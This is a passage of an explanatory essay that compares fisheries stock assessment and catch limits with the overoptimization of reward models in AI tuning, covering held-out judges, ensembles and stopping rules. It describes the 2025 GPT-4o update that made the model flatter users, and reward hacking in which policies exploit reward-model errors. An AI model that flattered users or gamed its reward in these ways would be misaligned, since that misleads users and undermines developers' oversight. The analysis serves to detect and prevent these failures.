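AI developers usually report how accurately a reward model predicts human comparisons that they held out of training. Those comparisons typically involve responses from an earlier policy, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well the reward model scores the responses that tuning produces.

Suppose a reward model always scores an answer with invented citations above one without, and the original policy invents citations once in 1,000 answers. A test set of 2,000 comparisons has 4,000 answers, so about four will have invented citations. If the reward model gets those comparisons wrong, its measured accuracy falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, and a developer may still see an acceptable 75%. If tuning raises the frequency of invented citations to 40%, about 48% of pairs will contain one answer with invented citations and one without, and the reward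 model will get all of those wrong. Even if it still gets 75% of the other pairs right, its overall accuracy drops to 39%.

To check the reward model, developers have to test responses from the tuned policy. They can use a held-out judge, an AI model that grades the responses but isn't used in training. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, only a stronger judge from another company showed the decline after step 240. A held-out judge can be expensive per answer but affordable overall, because it grades only a sample. But it may share the reward model's mistakes if it was trained on the same preference data or built from the same base model.

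Developers can also collect fresh human labels by showing people answers to the same prompts from the tuned policy and an earlier version, in random order and without saying which is which. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. If the tuned policy's true win rate is 45%, it would win fewer than half the comparisons in about 98% of such tests. With 100 comparisons per test, that falls to about 84%.

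When most readers make the same mistake, such as trusting a confident tone, an expert who looks up the citations or runs the code is more likely to catch the problem.

Retrospective analysis could also work for AI tuning, although this is an inference from fisheries practice. A developer can save a sample of responses from each stage of training, which, unlike a past fish stock, can be examined again later. A later judge or a new group of people can then grade all the responses, and the developer can compare the results with the scores recorded at the time. If scores for the latest stages regularly fall the most, the recent gains may be like the recoveries that vanished from the assessments of sole.

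### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It explained the failure in two reports, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

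OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and chooses how much weight each one gets. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

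Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations on prepared tests | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it | Users may like flattery |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | The concern was vague, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy |

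OpenAI launched the update because the results from users were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on how users reacted to the model's answers. If a model wins approval through flattery, its test results and its reward both rise. The testers' impressions were imprecise but less prone to this error.

The case for overruling the testers was not unreasonable at the time. In its reports, OpenAI did not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped every launch over a vague concern might release very little. The lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse, because staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI said it would add such tests, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers looked good, and let some users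 opt in to a trial before release.

### Choosing a check

A check with different errors can be more useful than a more accurate one. In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, the winning response's score was 4.6 points above the mean, but only 2.3 points of that were real. The table shows the average gain that three possible checks would report for the same response:

| Check | Standard deviation of its error | Correlation with the score's error | Reported gain |
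|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but independent | 1.0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Precise, with shared errors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Noisy, with shared errors | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

The independent check is right on average, and averaging over many prompts removes most of its noise. The precise check has half the error but overstates the gain by about 45%, however many prompts the developer uses. A developer could choose a check as follows:

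1. Write down who labelled the reward model's training data, which policy wrote the responses and which base model it started from. Look for checks that have little of this in common.
2. List flaws that could raise the score without improving the answer, such as flattery, padding or invented citations. Reject any check that would probably reward the same flaws.
3. Draw a few hundred responses from the tuned policy and get the most careful judgment of them available, for example from experts with time to verify each claim.
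4. Put all the ratings on the same scale. Subtract the careful judgment from the reward model's score and from each candidate check, and see how strongly the resulting errors correlate. Mistakes in the careful judgment push every correlation up, so compare the candidates with one another instead of looking for a correlation of zero.
5. Among checks that can still tell good answers from bad, prefer the one whose errors correlate least with the score's. Keep it out of training, and do not use it to pick the best version of the model, since that would be optimizing against it too.
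6. Rerun favourable results as often as unfavourable ones. If the check and the score disagree, look for the cause before averaging them.

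## Setting limits and deciding when to stop

In 1986 the managers of northern cod had warnings that the stock was smaller than they thought, but they had no agreed way to respond. Fisheries agencies now try to settle the response in advance by setting the biomass levels at which catches must fall, and sometimes a formula for the cuts. AI developers can likewise decide before a training run what will make them stop it.

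### Targets and limits

A reference point is a level of biomass or harvest rate against which managers judge a stock. A target is the level they want, and a limit is the level at which they expect serious harm, such as too few spawning fish to replenish the stock. Because assessments are noisy, managers who aim at a level will be on the wrong side of it about half the time. That is acceptable for a target but not for a limit, so managers have to set the two some distance apart.

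For decades MSY was the target. The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers stocks that straddle the 200-mile line or migrate widely, moved it towards being a limit. Its Annex II makes the fishing rate that produces MSY the minimum standard for a limit. Managers must keep the risk of crossing a limit very low, but need only stay within a target on average. The biomass that supports MSY (BMSY) can still be the rebuilding goal for an overfished stock. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile line, has used the rule directly. For one stock, NAFO (2021) lists a limit on fishing mortality of 0.3, equal to the MSY rate.

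Canada uses two biomass levels to sort stocks into three zones. A stock below the limit reference point, commonly 40% of BMSY, is in the critical zone, and managers should keep fishing to the lowest possible level. A stock above the upper stock reference, commonly 80% of BMSY, is in the healthy zone. Between the two levels is the cautious zone, where managers must reduce the catch progressively as the stock falls, as Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) explains in a briefing on northern cod.

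### A sloped harvest control rule

A harvest control rule turns these zones into a catch. Take the earlier Schaefer stock, with r = 0.4, a carrying capacity of 1,000,000 tonnes and a BMSY of 500,000. The limit is then 200,000 tonnes and the upper reference 400,000. Suppose the harvest rate is 0.2 above the upper reference and zero below the limit. In between, it follows a straight line:

harvest rate = 0.2 × (biomass − 200,000) / 200,000

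| Biomass (tonnes) | Harvest rate | Catch (tonnes) | Growth before the catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.20 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 400,000 | 0.20 | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.10 | 30,000 | 84,000 |
| 250,000 | 0.05 | 12,500 | 75,000 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 0 | 64,000 |

When the biomass drops by a quarter, from 400,000 to 300,000 tonnes, the catch drops by more than 60%, which leaves most of the growth to rebuild the stock. But the slope also magnifies errors in the biomass estimate. If assessors estimate 330,000 tonnes when there are 300,000, the rule allows a catch of 42,900 tonnes instead of 30,000, so a 10% overestimate of the biomass raises the catch by 43%.

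The rule still helps when the assessment is badly wrong. In an earlier example, r was really 0.32, managers always estimated twice the true biomass, and a fixed harvest rate of 0.2 drove the stock toward zero. Under the sloped rule, the same stock stops falling at about 167,000 tonnes. That is below the limit, but the managers don't know this because they believe they have 333,000 tonnes.

### Northern cod's falling limit

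Until 2023, Canada's limit for northern cod was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last period with moderate numbers of young fish. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2022/041* (2022) gives the 2021 stock as 411,000 tonnes, or 52% of the limit, so the limit was about 790,000 tonnes.

In October 2023 a scientific review moved the start of the assessment model from 1983 back to 1954 and added data on young cod and on capelin, the cod's main prey. It also replaced the limit with 40% of BMSY. The new model gave a slightly lower biomass for 2021, 368,000 tonnes, but this was 1.16 times the new limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) states that the stock's status changed because the limit fell, not because the biomass estimate rose.

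In *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, Regular (2025), the department's lead assessor for the stock, recommended a different limit, the spawning biomass that produces half the maximum number of young fish. Across models with different assumptions about natural deaths, that figure varied by 48,000 tonnes, while 40% of BMSY varied by about 260,000. The choice of years to average over could change BMSY by a million tonnes. The review chose the MSY-based limit because it also accounts for how much each young fish later contributes to the spawning stock, and because it matched national policy.

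The change mattered legally because Canadian law requires a rebuilding plan for a listed stock at or below its limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada was writing one for northern cod when the review began, according to its *Terms of Reference* (2023). *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, an infographic by the conservation group Oceana Canada, says the department then dropped the plan. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, welcomed the revision in *Turning the Tide* (2023) and noted its own long campaign to change the model and the limit. The union gains from higher catches, so it had an interest in where the limit was set, though that doesn't make the new limit wrong.

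The limit has kept falling, because the department recalculates BMSY at every assessment. Dividing each published biomass by its published ratio to the limit gives the values below:

| Assessment | Spawning biomass (tonnes) | Ratio to the limit | Implied limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 411,000 in 2021 | 0.52 | 790,000 |
| 2023 review | 368,000 in 2021 | 1.16 | 317,000 |
| 2024 | 342,000 in 2024 | 1.24 | 276,000 |
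| 2025 | 524,000 in 2025 | 2.02 | 259,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 in 2026 | 2.28 | 238,000 |

From the first row to the last, the biomass estimate rose by about a third and the limit fell by 70%. (The 2024 assessment puts the old limit roughly 40% higher than the new one, which does not fit these figures.) In September 2025 the department set the upper reference at 80% of BMSY. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that this put the start of the healthy zone 270,000 tonnes below what had recently been the top of the critical zone. The conservation group also notes that scientists set the limit, but managers set the upper reference, and industry can influence their choice.

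### Reopening the fishery

Before the reopening, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) estimated a 22% chance that the stock was still in the critical zone. It also projected that the stock would more likely than not shrink over the next three years, even with no fishing. In June 2024 the minister nevertheless ended the moratorium and set a commercial catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, up from about 13,000 under the small inshore fishery that had continued during the closure. SeafoodSource's *FFAW blames Canadian government for shortened cod season amid reopening dispute* reported that, according to court documents, the department had advised against reopening and the minister chose the option with the highest quota. Staff had also advised that reopening would comply with the Fisheries Act, according to a CBC report that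 Saving Seafood (2024) reposted.

The limit rose to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. No harvest control rule produced these numbers. Northern cod still has no target and no reference harvest rate. In June 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a ministerial briefing, described the framework for the stock as work in progress. The neighbouring northern Gulf stock, which is in the critical zone, does have a harvest control rule in its rebuilding plan.

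### Is the stock healthy?

The government bases its case on the newest assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), which gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the healthy zone. Estimated spawning biomass rose 60%, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. Natural deaths have declined since 2020, capelin are near their highest level since their own collapse, and fishing removed only about 4% of older cod in 2025. The department's announcement, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), put the total harvest rate at 12%, which implies a total catch of about 65,000 tonnes. For a catch of 64,301 tonnes a year, the assessment projected a 5% chance that the stock would be in the critical zone by 2029, and a 44% chance that it would be smaller than it is now.

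Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) argues that the stock's label has changed more than the stock itself, and that the department would have called the same biomass critically depleted a few years ago. Oceans North (2026) agrees that the stock is rebuilding but wanted total removals held at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes until the growth had lasted longer. It adds that nobody fully monitors the recreational catch, which may come to thousands of tonnes a year, and that the government had just expanded recreational fishing to seven days a week.

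Oceana Canada is right about the journey from "critical" to "healthy", most of which came from the lower limit. The department itself acknowledges that status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass supports. But Oceana Canada's claim that there has been no meaningful increase in cod contradicts the latest estimates for 2024 to 2026. Whether to believe those estimates is harder to say, because successive assessments have disagreed about the same years:

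| Year | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 462 | 541 | 284 |
| 2023 | 425 | 496 | 291 |
| 2024 | 342 | 444 | 338 |
| 2025 | | 524 | 449 |
| 2026 | | | 542 |

The figures are spawning biomass in thousands of tonnes. The first two assessments show the stock shrinking between 2022 and 2024, while the newest shows it growing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) warned that the model tended to underestimate biomass, but a year later the estimate for 2025 was 14% lower.

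Much of the instability came from the tagging data. Cod catches have risen but tag returns have not, so the tags imply less fishing, and hence a larger stock, than the surveys and catch records do. In 2026 the assessors left out all tagging data from 2020 onward. This removed the instability and probably lowered the biomass estimates, so it doesn't look like an attempt to make the stock seem healthier. But nobody yet knows why tag returns haven't kept up with catches. Crews may be reporting fewer of the tags they find, or the surveys may be missing cod. Leaving out one of two conflicting sources makes a model more stable even if the omitted source was the accurate one. The 2025 survey also had gaps that the model's error range doesn't account for.

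Defenders of the quota answer that annual assessments allow quick corrections. Carey Bonnell, an executive at a fishing company, made this point in interviews published by Sustainable Fisheries UW (2025). But Noel Cadigan, who used to model the stock for the department, said in CFJC Today's *Scientists question Ottawa more than doubling cod catch in Newfoundland and Labrador* (2025) that quotas are hard to reduce once raised. In 1989 the minister made only a fraction of the cut that the scientists had calculated, which supports Cadigan's view. Agreeing on a sloped rule now would make Bonnell's promise of quick corrections more credible.

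### Stopping rules for AI tuning

The simplest stopping rule is a divergence budget. The developer picks a KL divergence before training, perhaps based on the amount of preference data, and stops when training reaches it. This requires no new human judgments, and the limit stays the same even if the reward model overrates the responses. But like a fixed catch limit, the budget doesn't adjust to anything that happens after the developer sets it. A budget that suits best-of-n sampling can also be far too tight for reinforcement learning, which uses more divergence for the same gain.

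A developer can tie the decision to stop to what happens during the run by setting a floor on a held-out score. A held-out judge grades a sample of responses at intervals, and the developer stops the run if the score falls below the floor. In the medical-rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues, a floor of 60% on the stronger judge's score for science questions would have ended the run before most of the damage occurred.

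Stopping at the first drop below the best score so far is unreliable because of the optimizer's curse. Suppose quality has levelled off and the developer has measured it 12 times, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The highest of the 12 scores will average about 4 points above the true quality, so the next score will almost certainly be lower even if quality hasn't changed. A floor fixed in advance avoids this problem. To choose which saved version of the model to release, the developer can regrade the best few with fresh samples.

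### Stopping by geometry

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derived a rule that guarantees the true reward never falls, if the developer can say how wrong the proxy might be. They consider tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. A policy then corresponds to a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward.

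Each list can be treated as a point in space, and the points that some policy can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow shows how much the two rewards differ as measures of a policy.

Training that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible starts by moving straight along the proxy's arrow. If the angle between the arrows is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path meets a face of the solid, for example because the policy has stopped taking some action and can't reduce its frequency below zero. The path then has to follow the face, and this new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's arrow, which increases the risk that the true reward falls.

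Let φ be the angle between the current path and the proxy's arrow, and θ the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the two arrows. In the worst case the true arrow lies on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle of φ + θ from the path. The true reward can fall only if this exceeds 90°, which is the same as

cos φ < sin θ

The left side is the proxy's current gain per unit of distance divided by its full rate, the gain when moving straight along its arrow, so the developer can measure it without knowing the true reward. With θ = 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its full rate. If a face turns the path by 50°, the proxy rises at 64% of its full rate and training can continue, but at 70° it rises at 34% and training stops.

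The rule is pessimistic. In the 70° case, the true arrow could be 100° from the path, but it could also be only 40° away, and stopping would then give up a real gain. Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. Without a stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 data points. With the rule and a correct θ, the true reward never fell, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

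If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule. They suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments, but an estimate based on ordinary responses can be too low. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, a developer who saw only A and B, which make up 98% of outputs, would find that the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly, at an angle of 0°. Including C makes the angle 90°, because the angle calculation gives rare and common outputs equal weight. Language models have a vast number of possible outputs, and their frequencies would be hard to estimate, so the rule is more useful there for its reasoning than as a procedure.

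### When the model sets its own limit

A limit computed from a model can protect against some of that model's errors. In the earlier example, the stock settled at 167,000 tonnes because managers estimated its biomass at twice the true value. Their limit was fixed at 200,000 tonnes. If they had computed it from the same inflated assessment, it would have been 400,000, and the errors would have cancelled in the ratio of biomass to limit. The stock would have settled at about 310,000 tonnes, safely above the true limit.

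Errors about productivity have the opposite effect. If a stock fails to recover, a model may estimate that its natural death rate is high. That lowers BMSY and with it the limit, so the same number of fish looks healthier. The department's 2024 assessment warned of this effect. Other researchers have suggested that unreported catches explain much of what the northern cod model counts as natural mortality, and the 2023 review could not rule this out. If they are right, those catches have helped to lower the limit.

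Still, limits should not be frozen forever. Jake Rice, the department's former chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that changes in the ocean had put the old rebuilding target out of reach. If so, the lower limit is justified, but the expected yield should fall as well. In the Schaefer model, cutting the carrying capacity from 1,000,000 to 600,000 tonnes lowers the limit from 200,000 to 120,000 tonnes and MSY from 100,000 to 60,000. Northern cod has no reference harvest rate, so managers are not required to make both changes. Regular proposed separating the limit from the yield estimate, with a stable limit based on young fish and changing estimates of MSY to guide the yearly catch.

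In AI tuning, stopping only when the proxy reward stops rising is the extreme case of using a model to set its own limit. In the three-output example, this rule would never trigger in time because the proxy rises throughout. The geometric rule also uses the proxy, but its protection comes from θ, which must be set from a source other than the proxy. A held-out judge offers the same protection only if it doesn't share the reward model's errors.

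Developers sometimes have good reasons to replace a judge or move a floor during a project. They can then regrade saved responses from earlier stages by the new standard. If the old responses' scores rise as much as those of the latest ones, the gain comes from the new standard rather than from a better policy. The same test applied to northern cod shows that, by the limit adopted in 2023, the stock had already been out of the critical zone since 2016.

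## Sizing the margin for error

Fisheries agencies use sigma (σ), the standard deviation of an estimate's error on a logarithmic scale, to calculate how far to stay from a limit. With a σ of 0.2, about two thirds of estimates fall within roughly 20% of the true value.

### A 5% risk of being below the limit

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on fishing in the Northeast Atlantic. It calls the limit biomass Blim, and adds a higher, precautionary level called Bpa:

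Bpa = Blim × e^(1.645σ)

In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. So if a stock's estimated biomass is at Bpa, there is a 5% chance that its true biomass is below Blim. Magnusson explains in a note to ICES's software that managers can compare the current estimate with Bpa to tell whether they are at least 95% sure that the stock is above Blim.

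When σ is 0.2, the multiplier is e^0.329, or 1.39. *The ICES MSY approach to reference point estimation is not precautionary* (Winker, Cardinale and colleagues, 2025) lists a Blim of 14,298 tonnes for the pollack stock of the Celtic Seas and the English Channel, and a Bpa of 19,869 tonnes, which is 1.39 times as much. A more precise assessment needs a smaller margin. For a hake stock with a σ of 0.147, ICES (2025) sets Bpa at 78,405 tonnes, 27% above the Blim of 61,563 tonnes.

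For most stocks, Bpa is also the biomass at which ICES starts to advise a lower harvest rate, as Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues (2022) explain in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)*. A larger σ therefore makes ICES advise cuts sooner. But governments don't have to follow the advice. Norway's Institute of Marine Research (2025) reported that managers had set the 2025 quota for Northeast Arctic cod above the scientific advice, even though the stock had fallen below Bpa.

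### An accepted chance of overfishing

US managers apply the margin to the catch instead of the biomass. They start from the overfishing limit, the catch that corresponds to MSY, and choose P*, the acceptable probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit. In the West Coast system described in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026), the council's scientists choose σ and the council chooses P*, up to 45%.

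A joint staff report by the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council (2025) explains that the scientists treat the estimated overfishing limit as the median of a lognormal distribution. The permitted catch is therefore

catch = overfishing limit × e^(zσ)

where z is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share P* of values below it. For a P* of 40%, z is −0.253. The table gives the catch as a percentage of the overfishing limit:

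| σ | P* = 45% | P* = 40% | P* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 96% | 91% | 55% |
| 1 | 88% | 78% | 19% |
| 2 | 78% | 60% | 4% |

The first row corresponds to the 37% variation among assessments that Ralston and colleagues found for well-studied West Coast stocks. The last row suits stocks with very little data. For one data-poor part of the cowcod stock, the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *2023 and 2024 groundfish harvest specifications under default harvest control rules* (2021) list a P* of 40% and a cut of 39.8%, which is what the formula gives for a σ of 2. Yelloweye rockfish, which has much better data, had a cut of only 14.4% at the same P*, from 97 to 83 tonnes, in the council's *Preferred 2021 and 2022 harvest specifications* (2020). That implies a σ of about 0.61.

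The 40% is the risk of a catch above the overfishing limit, while ICES's 5% is the risk of a stock below Blim, so the higher number is not necessarily more reckless. Exceeding the overfishing limit slightly for one year does little harm if later catches are lower, but a stock below Blim may produce too few young fish to recover quickly.

The choice of P* still matters. The North Pacific council allows up to 49%, while several others choose 40% or less. In 2025 the West Coast staff examined a proposal to raise their maximum to 49.9%. With a σ of 0.5, this increase would reduce the cut from 6% to about 0.1%.

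Estimates of σ have risen as scientists have looked at more sources of error. The West Coast council originally based σ on how much estimates of past biomass varied between successive assessments. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits*, warned that this could understate the uncertainty, because an overfishing limit also depends on the estimated MSY harvest rate and applies to a future year. The council adopted new values in 2019 and made σ increase with the age of the assessment. In its specifications for 2023 and 2024, the cut was 8.3% for darkblotched rockfish, last assessed in 2017, and 9.1% for chilipepper rockfish, last assessed in 2015, both at a P* of 45%.

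The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council's *OFL CV guidance document* (2020) reports an analysis in which the standard deviation of a typical overfishing limit was about as large as the limit itself. This corresponds to a σ of 0.83. At a P* of 40%, the resulting cut is 19%, twice the cut for a σ of 0.36.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

Developers can build a similar margin into a reward model's scores. They train several reward models, called an ensemble, and score each response by

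score = mean − λ × spread

Here the mean and spread (standard deviation) are those of the models' scores for that response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one response has a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 0.2, and another has a mean of 2.6 and a spread of 0.9. The second ranks higher on the mean alone. With λ = 1, the first ranks higher, by 1.8 to 1.7, because the models' scores for it vary much less.

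The fisheries formulas have the same form on a logarithmic scale. At a P* of 40%, the logarithm of the permitted catch is the logarithm of the overfishing limit minus 0.253σ. If the errors in the ensemble's mean were normally distributed and the spread measured their size correctly, a λ of 0.253 would leave a 40% chance that the penalized score was still too high. A λ of 1 would leave a 16% chance, and a λ of 1.645 a 5% chance.

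*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of ensembles on language models. The researchers followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. Each ensemble consisted of five proxies trained on the same comparisons, differing only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their training data. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

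They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n sampling and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. All three methods improved the result, so much of the benefit probably came from averaging out random errors. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when they used the plain mean, but it never fell with the two cautious methods, even at n = 12,500, the largest number of draws they tried.

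Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty (strength 0.01). A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Their penalty uses the variance, which is the square of the spread, and they found that a λ of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling. With that formula, the second response in the earlier example would win by about 2.2 to 2.0. Developers therefore can't reuse a value of λ with a different formula, or with a reward model that scores on a different scale.

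### Errors that the models share

An ensemble's spread reveals only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each model's error has two independent parts: one that all the models share, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and one of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The models disagree by about 0.3. The error in the average of five models is

√(0.8² + 0.3²/5) = 0.81

The true uncertainty is therefore almost three times the spread. Adding more models hardly helps, since the error can never fall below 0.8.

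The proxies in the experiment by Coste and colleagues had much in common, including their base model and every wrong label. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that reward models built from separately pretrained base models made a better ensemble than models that differed only in their final training. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because all the members sometimes overrated the same bad responses. When that happens, the penalty for disagreement is too small to offset the inflated score.

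Fisheries margins have the same weakness, because the σ in ICES's formula is the assessment's own estimate of its error. The margin for hake uses a σ of 0.147. If the true σ were 0.36, close to the variation among assessments on the US West Coast, a stock estimated to be exactly at Bpa would have a 25% chance of being below the limit instead of 5%.

A bias can cancel the margin, because σ describes only the scatter of the errors. Suppose a council chooses a P* of 40% with a σ of 0.5, but its overfishing limits are typically 11.5% too high, the same as the average overstatement of relative biomass that Edgar and colleagues found. The real chance of overfishing is then 49%, close to the 50% it would be with no margin and no bias. If the limits were twice what they should be, the chance would be 87%.

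Some risks are unrelated to the estimate. The margin for Norwegian spring-spawning herring also rests on a σ of 0.147, but governments have not agreed on how to share the catch, and each sets its own quota. The total catch exceeded the advised catch every year from 2013 to 2021, by 10 to 65% (Marine Institute, Ireland, 2022). ICES had judged the management plan precautionary, but its evaluation did not include this repeated overshoot.

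The limit can also be wrong. Albertsen and colleagues found that Blim was below 10% of unfished biomass for about half the stocks they analysed, a low level by international standards. If a limit is 5% of unfished biomass, adding a 39% margin gives a threshold of only 7%. The ocean can change too, and ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) treats reference points based on MSY as valid for 5 to 10 years at most.

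### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

If reward models can agree on a wrong score, developers need a warning sign other than disagreement, such as how unfamiliar a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method that trains a second model to make predictions about ordinary responses. This model's predictions are usually worse for unusual responses, so the method lowers a response's score more when the prediction error is larger. This can catch a strange response that every reward model scores highly, but it also penalizes responses that are unusual because they are very good.

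*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) proves that best-of-n sampling can get worse when n is too large, and proposes an alternative whose guarantee does not weaken with more draws. The alternative limits the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. This divergence is one less than the sum, over all responses, of the squared probability under the tuned policy divided by the probability under the original.

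The earlier example of heavy-tailed error shows the difference. The policy in that example raised the probability of one response from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. Its KL divergence is 40,000 times smaller than that of best-of-1,000 sampling, but its chi-squared divergence is only five times smaller, at about 100 compared with 500 or so.

A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, explains why this divergence is useful:

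rise in average error ≤ (standard deviation of error) × √(chi-squared divergence)

The standard deviation here is for responses from the original policy, which developers can sample and check. If that standard deviation is 1 point and the chi-squared divergence is at most 4, tuning can inflate the average score by at most 2 points. Limiting KL divergence gives no such guarantee when the error is heavy-tailed.

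However, the result depends on knowing the standard deviation, which a few rare, huge errors can dominate. A developer who checks several hundred ordinary responses will probably miss those errors. In the example above, the standard deviation is infinite, so the inequality gives no protection, although the chi-squared divergence still shows that the policy is unusual.

None of these methods determines how far a given dataset allows tuning to go. Aouad and colleagues note that researchers studying pessimism and ensembles often take the reward model as given, without asking what divergence budget its training data can support.

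### Aiming below the estimated optimum

Since no formula covers every error, managers can also aim for less than the maximum sustainable yield. In *Why fisheries collapse and what to do about it* (1996), Roughgarden and Smith argued that managers should keep stocks above the biomass that produces the maximum, as a form of natural insurance.

The earlier Schaefer stock, with r = 0.4 and an MSY of 100,000 tonnes, shows how this insurance works. At a biomass of 750,000 tonnes, it can sustain a fixed catch of only 75,000 tonnes, but its growth rises if a bad year shrinks it. With the catch unchanged, the stock makes up about 20% of a small shortfall each year, and it can recover from any loss that leaves more than 250,000 tonnes. The fixed catch also remains sustainable if r turns out to be as low as 0.3.

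Giving up a quarter of the catch is a large sacrifice, but a modest margin loses much less if managers set a harvest rate instead of a fixed catch. The share of the catch lost is the square of the proportional error in the rate, so fishing at 80% of the best rate loses only 4% of the catch and leaves 20% more fish. The same rule holds for d, the square root of the KL divergence, in the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues. In the earlier illustration, where the gain peaked at 148 responses, 80% of the best d corresponds to about 34 responses, and stopping there loses 4% of the possible gain.

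The next table therefore applies to both formulas. It shows what share of the maximum a manager or developer loses by aiming for all or part of the estimated optimum when that estimate is wrong.

| True optimum, compared with the estimate | Aim at 100% of the estimate | Aim at 80% | Aim at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 100% | 36% | 4% |
| Two thirds as large | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Equal | 0% | 4% | 16% |
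| A quarter larger | 4% | 13% | 27% |

Aiming for 80% of the estimated optimum loses 4% when the estimate is right, but reduces the loss by 64 percentage points when the true optimum is half as large. If the four cases were equally likely, the average loss would be 32% for the full estimate, 14% for 80% of it and 12% for 60%. A developer or manager who thinks large overestimates are very unlikely should choose a smaller margin.

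Fishing below the recommended rate may reduce catches of real fish stocks less than the Schaefer model predicts. Winker and colleagues simulated four European stocks and reduced fishing mortality to between 49 and 64% of the rate that ICES's standard method recommends. Long-term catches fell by 4 or 5%, compared with the roughly 13 to 26% that the Schaefer model would predict, and spawning biomass rose by between 20 and 80%. At the full recommended rate, three of the four stocks had more than a 5% chance of falling below Blim. Winker and colleagues conclude that ICES should treat the MSY rate as an upper limit instead of a target. Four stocks are a small sample, and the calculation covers the weight of the catch, not the income or jobs that a fleet would lose while the stock grew.

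### What caution cost on the US West Coast

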